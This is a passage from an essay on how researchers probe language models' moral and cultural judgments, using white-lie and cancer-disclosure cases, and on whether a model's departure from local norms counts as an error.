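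The 55% figure is less certain, because another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of the advice, they agreed on only 66% of it. Even so, the models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first, and in 9.2% when they just responded to the dispute. A model that calls the guest dishonest in a multiple-choice test might well reassure her in conversation.

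White lies may be especially prone to this instability. When the models initially found no one at fault, rewriting the case changed the verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when they had blamed the other person. The gift case has a generous host and a guest who wants to be kind, so it is probably a dispute in which no one is at fault.

Even the method of generating an answer can change the result. A model can always choose the most probable next word (greedy decoding) or draw words at random according to their probabilities (random sampling). Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two methods on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between the models' answers and people's. When a small Mistral model reasoned before answering, its difference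 from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The difference between Americans and Britons was 0.009, and the largest difference between any two countries he compared was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. So, depending on the method, the same model could look about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or farther from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. All four models he tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less between methods.

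### Ratings too coarse for small differences

A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still differ greatly from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes a study in *Scientific Reports* led by Matthew Grizzard. The study compared the ratings that GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model predicted for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did and bad acts lower.

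One model used only 9 different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because an average of many people's ratings can fall anywhere between two points on a scale, and a single person rating 60 situations would also repeat scores.

Getting the same score in every run is still a serious problem when the groups differ by less than one step on the scale. For the dinner guest, a model that always answered 4 would be closer to the Chinese average (4.42), and one that always answered 5 would be closer to the American average (4.70). The nearest country would depend on how the model rounded, and more runs wouldn't help if they all gave the same number.

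### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which someone sees a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit a crime. The models answered one of three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would ("Do you report it?"). The 1,296 prompts covered fraud, burglary and assault at four levels of seriousness.

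When asked what is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90%. The rates were much lower when the models predicted what people do, and varied far more with the closeness of the relationship. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who is burgling a house, because justice outweighs friendship, but that people don't, because loyalty holds them back. The models' own decisions were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions.

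These answers are consistent, since people also expect others to fall short of what is right. But a probe's results about culture could depend on which question is used. A model might correctly answer that many Chinese families keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient, which would make it look well informed about Chinese custom. The same model might look Western if it were asked whether families should do this and said no. The human baseline also has to match the question. Relatives' reports of what they did can be compared with the model's prediction, but not with its view of what is acceptable.

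Yes-or-no questions can also skew the results. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports research in which models answered "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas and favoured inaction over action. In the grandmother's case, "no" means silence if the question is "Should the doctor tell her?" and disclosure if it is "Should the doctor keep it from her?" Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question in 40% of runs and to the second in 20%. These results suggest 40% and 80% support for telling her, which average to 60%. Averaging removes the preference for "no" if it is equally strong in both versions, but it doesn't remove a preference for inaction, because keeping quiet is the inactive choice in both.

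A probe's result can also depend on whether the model is allowed to decline to choose. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. The forced choice may have created the preference or exposed a weak one that the neutral option concealed. If a probe offered "it depends on the family" as an answer in the grandmother case, a model's lean towards disclosure could disappear in the same way.

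### What a country's average hides

A model can match a country's average without having learned much about its people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that a country label can move a model's answers towards the attitudes people there hold or towards what others say about them, and that matching the average doesn't show which has happened. Adding details such as age and education to the label can help distinguish the two. If the model has learned how opinion varies within the country, each detail should improve the match. If it has a single assumption attached to the country's name, the name alone should produce most of the match. The paper's evidence from the European Social Survey favoured the second explanation.

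Errors for different groups within a country can also cancel out, as *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) warns. In the Los Angeles survey, a model that gave the overall Korean American figure for every age group would match the total exactly but overstate support for telling the patient by 22 points among those aged 81 or over. *Demographic Pluralism* tested its own prediction method for this problem. Combining several perspectives reduced the error by 32.9% for countries and 29.9% for groups within them, so the improvement did not come only from errors cancelling.

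A country may not have a single norm for a model to match. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed with each other least when judging situations set in their own country, perhaps because familiarity makes the rules seem more negotiable. A model could match the majority's choice and still misjudge how divided people were. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects to treating countries as cultures because this hides differences of ethnicity, language and religion. One benchmark it criticizes uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture".

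### Closest to one group but close to neither

Suppose that 70% of group A and 60% of group B accept the guest's lie, and that a model accepts it in every run. The model is 30 points from A and 40 from B, so a researcher could truthfully report that it is "closest to A". But the two groups are only 10 points apart, so the model is three times as far from A as B is. If the model had rejected the lie in every run, it would have been 70 points from A and 60 from B, making it "closest to B". Any model that always gives the same verdict will be closest to whichever group gives that verdict more often.

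Models can be nearly this uniform on hard questions. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports a study led by Penn State researchers in which models had to choose between patients who needed a transplant. The models expressed little of the indecision that people had shown in earlier studies.

Whether this makes a model unlike people depends on what its answers are meant to represent. Ye and colleagues distinguish studies that treat a model as one individual from those that treat it as a population. As an individual, the model in this example would be unremarkable, since most people in both groups accept the lie. It would agree with a randomly chosen member of A 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen members of A would agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. As a population, it would resemble neither group, because no one in it would object to the lie. Neither interpretation gives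 a reason to say that the model judges by A's standards.

Libovický found a similar case. Even in the setup where the Mistral model's average answers came closest to Americans', its squared difference from them was more than twice that between the British and Americans. He also examined which opinions go together, such as whether people who want religion to play a stronger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. On his measure of how far these patterns differ, pairs of countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, but the Mistral model was 1.62 from the Americans in that same setup. A model could likewise match Americans' average acceptance of white lies and of medical silence, yet combine the two views in a way that few Americans do.

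The human figures are uncertain too. If the researcher had questioned 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference between A and B would be about 13 points, so it would be unclear whether the groups differed at all. Running the model more times would not reduce this uncertainty.

### How much does translation distort?

A probe in several languages could mistake a poor translation for a cultural difference. Some recent evidence suggests this is a smaller problem than it seems. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) translated English social media posts into Polish and tested whether programs could still identify moral themes such as care and loyalty. The programs did almost as well as on the English originals, typically scoring 0.01 to 0.02 lower on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

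*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used Chinese and English to separate the language of a moral question from the language in which the model reasons. It estimated the bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations, while the observed effects exceeded 1.6, so translation errors could hardly explain the main results.

A question about lying is a harder test than one about loyalty, because its answer can depend on a single word. Loyalty may be a theme throughout a post, so readers can still recognize it despite one clumsy phrase. But Japanese and Korean don't readily distinguish lies from honest mistakes, so even a careful translation of "Did she lie?" may have a slightly different meaning.

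Using only English would avoid translation but create another distortion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that they understate how much norms vary between societies. In 16 societies, asking in the local language instead of English removed 69% of this shortfall for Claude Opus 4.6, 53% for GPT-5.4, and less than a quarter for the other two. An English-only probe would therefore exaggerate how rigid these models are, some more than others.

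### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' ethical competence and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully prepared scenarios. Users are more likely to ask for help with a specific message, such as a note thanking an aunt for a scarf they find ugly. A model's judgments about white lies in general may not predict what it drafts in such cases.

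In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction for values such as benevolence and power. They gave eight open models two standard questionnaires. They also took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. This gave two rankings of each model's values, one from its questionnaire answers and one from the replies it was likely to produce.

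The two questionnaires correlated strongly with each other (average rank correlation 0.74) but only weakly with the ranking from replies (0.31 and 0.28). People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the same replies they identified with, so the weak correlations for models were not simply due to the choice of replies.

One explanation is that models can tell what questionnaire items measure. They could usually identify the value or trait an item was about, but did very badly at this for the realistic replies. When Song and colleagues disguised the personality items, for example by replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", the models' answers became less consistent. A question such as "Is it acceptable to lie to spare someone's feelings?" is as transparent as the undisguised items, and a model trained to be honest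 may recognize it as a question about honesty.

Personas produced realistic changes in the questionnaire answers but not in the replies. Song and colleagues told models to answer as people of a certain age, sex, education or political leaning, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between real groups. On a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. The study did not test national personas. If they work the same way, a model told to answer as a Korean could give survey answers typical of Koreans and still draft the same letter to the grandmother.

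The replies came from a fixed set, so the study doesn't show what the models would write freely. It also examines broad values rather than lying. But it is still a good reason to include some ordinary requests in any probe.

### A test that could settle the question

A better test would start with groups whose judgments differ. The strongest candidates so far are Americans and Koreans for nondisclosure, and Americans and Ecuadorians for white lies. The evidence for both differences is old, and the Koreans lived in Los Angeles, so researchers should run new surveys in all three countries. They should also survey a second Western country to measure how much two Western groups normally differ. For the medical cases, they should question patients and relatives separately.

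An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference on one case, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 360 people per group. A 40-point difference like the one in Los Angeles requires about 20. Researchers who want to keep only the cases that divide the groups should choose them using half of each sample and compare the groups using the other half. Otherwise, they would partly be selecting differences that arose by chance.

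People and models should read the same cases, including at least a dozen white lies and a dozen diagnoses. Khan and colleagues found that grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions agreed with a grouping based on all six at close to chance level. So a model that matches Ecuadorians on compliments may not match them on excuses or promises. Each case should have three versions, in which the speaker says something false, says something true but misleading, or says nothing. It should also state the speaker's motive and, in the medical cases, what the patient already believes.

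Researchers should write new cases, because models may have seen the well-known ones in training. They should write some of these first in Korean or Spanish. Wu and Piper avoided using language models to translate their stories, so that a model's interpretation would not influence the human readers. They also required participants to pass a comprehension question. Both precautions would suit this test, but people fluent in both languages should also check how each translation expresses "lie" and "acceptable".

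The prompt's language and its country label should vary independently, so that their effects can be separated. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* acknowledges that some of its comparisons partly mixed the effect of the country with that of the prompt, because its American prompts came in only one version. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which a model favours telling the grandmother.

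| | No label | American label | Korean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 84% | 86% | 70% |
| Asked in Korean | 76% | 78% | 62% |

A study that compared only American-labelled English prompts with Korean-labelled Korean ones would find a 24-point drop. The full table shows that the label accounts for 16 of those points and the language for 8. If the human difference were 40 points, the model would reproduce 60% of it with both cues, but only 40% with the label alone. Some bilingual participants should answer in each language, since people's judgments can also change with the language of the question.

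Each model should answer every prompt about 50 times, with random sampling. The researchers should ask both "Should the doctor tell her?" and "Should the doctor keep it from her?", and present the options in both orders. With 24 cases, three versions, six combinations of language and label, and four forms of the question, each model would give 86,400 answers for one pair of countries. Ng and Kasneci collected two-thirds as many in their robot study, so this is manageable. A smaller set of ordinary requests, such as asking for a thank-you note for the scarf or a script for the doctor, would show whether the verdicts carry over to what the model writes.

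The researchers should score verdicts and stated rationales separately, because a rationale may not describe what produced the verdict. The scorers should not know which prompt produced each answer. The researchers should compare the model's full distribution of verdicts with each human group's, and report both which group is nearest to the model and how far apart the groups are.

Khan and colleagues recommend registering such studies in advance, so that researchers can't choose the wording that gives the most striking result. A registered rule might count a model's default as Western only if its verdicts meet two conditions on the cases that divide the groups. The verdicts must be closer to the American answers than to the Korean or Ecuadorian ones under every form of the question. They must also be at least as close to the American answers as the second Western country's answers are. The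 model that always accepts the guest's lie would probably fail the second condition. If the nearest group changed when the options were reversed, the researchers should report that the probe could not place the model.

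## Does a gap from local norms show that the model is wrong?

A gap from local norms does not by itself show that a model is wrong. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders in the World Values Survey said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also answered "never". Its answer is far from the Tajik norm, but few people would want a developer to correct it. Before calling such a gap an error, a researcher needs a reason to think the model should have given the local answer.

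*The Specification Trap* (2025) traces this problem to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "Most families here conceal a cancer diagnosis" implies "the model should advise concealment" only if we add a premise, such as "a model should advise what most local families do". More data about families would not supply that premise. A developer could assume a moral principle and use data only to fill in the details, but would then have to defend the principle.

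Research on cultural alignment often assumes, without saying so, that a gap from local norms shows the model is wrong. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that benchmarks define success as resembling a reference without explaining why that reference is the right one. *The Culture Within* counts an answer as "misaligned" if its main recommendation contradicts the documented local norm, which assumes that the norm deserves support. By contrast, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with the World Values Survey but states that a closer match does not make a model morally correct. The word "alignment" invites confusion because, as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) points out, researchers use it both for a match with some population's values and for a property of the model itself.

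### Do less Western models respect rights less?

Zhou and colleagues asked whether making models less WEIRD might have a downside. They gave the survey's questions to five models and ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched each model's. They used a rank correlation (τ) to compare these rankings with how the countries rank on each part of WEIRD.

Next, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then did the same with three regional charters. The table gives each model's correlation for the "Western" part of WEIRD and the percentage of its answers that violated at least one article.

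| Model | Western lean (τ) | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, which is the gap between those two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most Western-leaning model, had nearly the same rate as Qwen under that declaration and the highest rate of all under the Southeast Asian charter. Llama 3 leaned West almost as much as GPT-4 and had the highest rates under the Arab and African charters. GPT-4 may simply have been the best model of the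 five. The differences are also small. The survey categories listed in the paper contain about 280 questions, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is probably about ten answers.

The printed examples do not show less Western models agreeing more often with discriminatory statements either. GPT-3.5 agreed with three of the five such statements: that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, that men should be the ones to provide for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. BLOOM and Llama 3 each agreed with two, Qwen with one and GPT-4 with none. Zhou and colleagues chose these statements as illustrations, so they are not a representative sample. The pattern is clearer among people. Respondents in countries such as Kenya and Zimbabwe were more likely to agree with such statements than respondents in New Zealand or Australia.

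The scoring has weaknesses too. The three judging models matched human decisions on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of those answers were violations, a judge that never found any would have matched them on about 86%. Some of the "violations" were also claims about what happens rather than endorsements. GPT-4 and BLOOM, for example, each lost a mark for answering that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates. Similarly, a model that accurately reported how often families deceive patients could seem to approve of it.

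The regional charters weaken the idea that rights are only a Western standard, because Zhou and colleagues found most of the charters' articles fundamentally similar to those of the Universal Declaration. They also make it harder to say what the local norm is, because a model cannot match both a country's survey answers and a charter its government has signed when the two conflict.

### Following the people the model serves

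There is a good argument for following local norms. A model that gave everyone the same moral advice would spread the views of a few countries, and its users would have to live with the consequences among their own relatives and neighbours. General rules can also miss obligations that come from a particular relationship. The grandmother's son, for example, may owe her something different from what her doctor owes her. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cites Varshney's argument that alignment should consider *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duty, as well as universal principles.

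*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that if success means matching a survey, a single model can suit at most one culture. A model could avoid this problem by adapting to each user, but that would still leave open whose view of the local norm it should adopt.

In the grandmother's case, people within the culture disagree about the norm. Hu and colleagues explain that Chinese families see concealment as serving the Confucian value of harmony (*he*), but it conflicts with two other Confucian virtues, righteousness (*yi*) and trustworthiness (*xin*). Nie Jingbao goes further in *Medical Ethics in China*, arguing that telling patients the truth is a long-forgotten Chinese tradition. BMJ's *Book Review* (2012) objects that he sometimes equates behaviour with value, since the conduct of celebrated doctors in ancient China does not prove what people there valued.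 The same objection applies to treating today's concealment as proof of Chinese values, especially as many of the Nanjing staff who left the decision to families favoured telling the patient.

Relatives and patients also judge the custom differently. Li, of the University of Otago's Bioethics Centre, interviewed people in China about family-centred consent procedures and found harms that included delayed treatment, psychological abandonment and patients losing the chance to manage their own illness. If the son asks a model for advice, following "the people it serves" could mean following him or his mother.

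A model can also favour a custom that nobody present wants to follow. *Whose Norms?* tested this with everyday situations in which someone's preference conflicted with local custom, such as wanting to start a meal in India before the host. A small Mistral model favoured the custom even when both people preferred to depart from it. Averaged across models, personal preference counted for least when both people came from the same country. If this carried over to medicine, a Chinese patient in a Chinese hospital who wanted to know the truth would be less likely to hear it than a foreign patient there who wanted the same.

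Following local custom is easier to defend in the case of the scarf than in the case of the invented directions in Ecuador. The host and the guest probably both know how people there receive gifts, and he loses little if her praise is insincere. The stranger asking for directions may not know the custom and ends up lost.

### A right that holds everywhere

Unless she is told her diagnosis, the grandmother can't weigh up treatments, settle her affairs or choose where to spend her last months. She loses these choices even if her relatives mean well and her neighbours approve. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* holds that all patients have a legal and ethical right to information about their condition. On this view, a model is not wrong to favour telling her, even in a place where most families prefer silence.

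Evidence about what patients want cannot settle whether families have a right to decide about disclosure. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* describes a study in Taiwan in which data from terminally ill patients did not support the claim that families have a legitimate right to do so. But patients' wishes count against that claim only if those wishes determine who may decide, and the families dispute this.

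The family's prediction that the news would harm the grandmother is testable. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which telling patients did not worsen their overall quality of life, and fully informed patients had more vitality. But families may be more willing to tell patients who are already coping well, so the review does not prove that telling her would be harmless.

A developer who adopts universal rights still has to interpret them. None of the Universal Declaration's thirty articles mentions a diagnosis, and its rights can conflict, as free expression and privacy do. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, in English and seven other languages. Most models endorsed the restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than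 in English. On a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

Someone who believes that rights hold everywhere would call this difference a fault, but someone who wants models to follow local norms would first ask whether Hindi speakers also accept such restrictions more readily than Spanish speakers. The study's data can't show whether they do, because the only human comparison came from four people who rated 20 scenarios.

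Instructions could also override a rule about rights. When the prompt told Gemma 3 to defend government authority, its average rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. A hospital that told a model to respect families' decisions might get a similar shift.

### Describing the norms and leaving the choice open

A model could tell the son that many families in his area delay the news, that most patients say they want to know, and that the doctor may refuse to lie. It could then leave the decision to the son instead of giving a verdict. This treats him as capable of making a moral decision and does not impose a foreign standard on him.

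But the person asking would then make the choice, even though the illness is his mother's and she may not know that anyone is discussing it. The model's description can also influence him, because concealment looks normal if the model begins with what most families do, but looks like a failure to listen if it begins with what most patients want.

This approach suits the scarf example better, because the guest who asks for advice is also the person who has to answer her host. In either case, a benchmark may penalize this approach. *The Culture Within* rates a response as only "partially aligned" if it refuses to choose between incompatible answers, even if it describes the local norm perfectly.

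### Asking the patient

Clinicians often try to avoid choosing between telling and concealing by asking the patient who should receive the news, as *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* advises. If the grandmother declines to know, her doctor should respect that but ask again at important points in her care. The article allows doctors to withhold a prognosis on their own judgment only in rare cases, when they fear the distress could make a patient suicidal or unable to make decisions.

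The doctor also needs to ask how much she wants to know and when. In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a survey of the general public, only 2.7% wanted no information about a cancer diagnosis, but fewer than a third wanted to know everything right away. Most wanted the diagnosis with only a general prognosis, or wanted to hear the prognosis eventually. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* recommends adapting the conversation to each patient instead of assuming they would rather not know.

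Asking the patient sometimes resolves the conflict. If the grandmother says "talk to my son", the doctor can respect both her right to decide and her family's wish. Relatives can ask too. In one family that Hu and colleagues interviewed, a relative asked the patient whether she could accept that she might not live long. She joked, "Of course, otherwise the earth would be unlivable," and the relative then told her the diagnosis step by step.

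In other cases, asking doesn't resolve the conflict. Relatives who don't want the grandmother told may not want her asked either, because "How much would you like to know?" suggests that something is seriously wrong. They may also feel that part of their duty is to spare her the decision, whereas a doctor who asks her has already assumed that the decision is hers. If her son is sitting beside her, she may defer to him because he expects it.

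Asking the patient also depends on her ability to decide and the doctor's willingness to act on her answer. About half of patients with high-grade brain tumours have a reduced capacity to make medical decisions at diagnosis, so someone else may have to choose for them. Another mother in the Jiangsu interviews asked the doctor what was wrong with her. He immediately called in her relative, and the two of them discussed with the rest of the family how much more to tell her.

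A model that advises the doctor to ask the patient is therefore not neutral, because this advice gives her the final say, even though she can choose to let her family decide.

### One result, several verdicts on the model

Suppose a model has to decide for a Chinese family whether to tell a patient her diagnosis, and it answers "tell her" rather than "keep silent" in 85% of runs. In the Chinese studies that Hu and colleagues cite, about half of relatives concealed the diagnosis and about 90% of patients wanted to know it. Whether the model did well depends on whether we think it should follow relatives' practice, patients' wishes or some other standard.

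| What the model should do | How the result looks |
|---|---|
| Match what relatives do | It favours telling her by 35 points too much |
| Match what patients want | It is within 5 points of the target |
| Uphold a right to be told, unless she has declined | It is wrong in the 15% of runs that favour silence |
| Describe the norms without choosing | It is wrong in every run, but the question gave it no alternative |
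| Advise the doctor to ask her | The probe cannot tell, because asking was not an option |

Repeating the probe would make the 85% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which row to use. Adding "ask her first" as an option would show whether the model chooses it, but not whether that is the right choice.

Some faults would count against a model whichever row a researcher chose. If it told the son that Chinese patients generally don't want to know, it would be factually wrong. If its advice changed when the researcher reversed the order of the options, the change would have nothing to do with the grandmother, her family or their culture.
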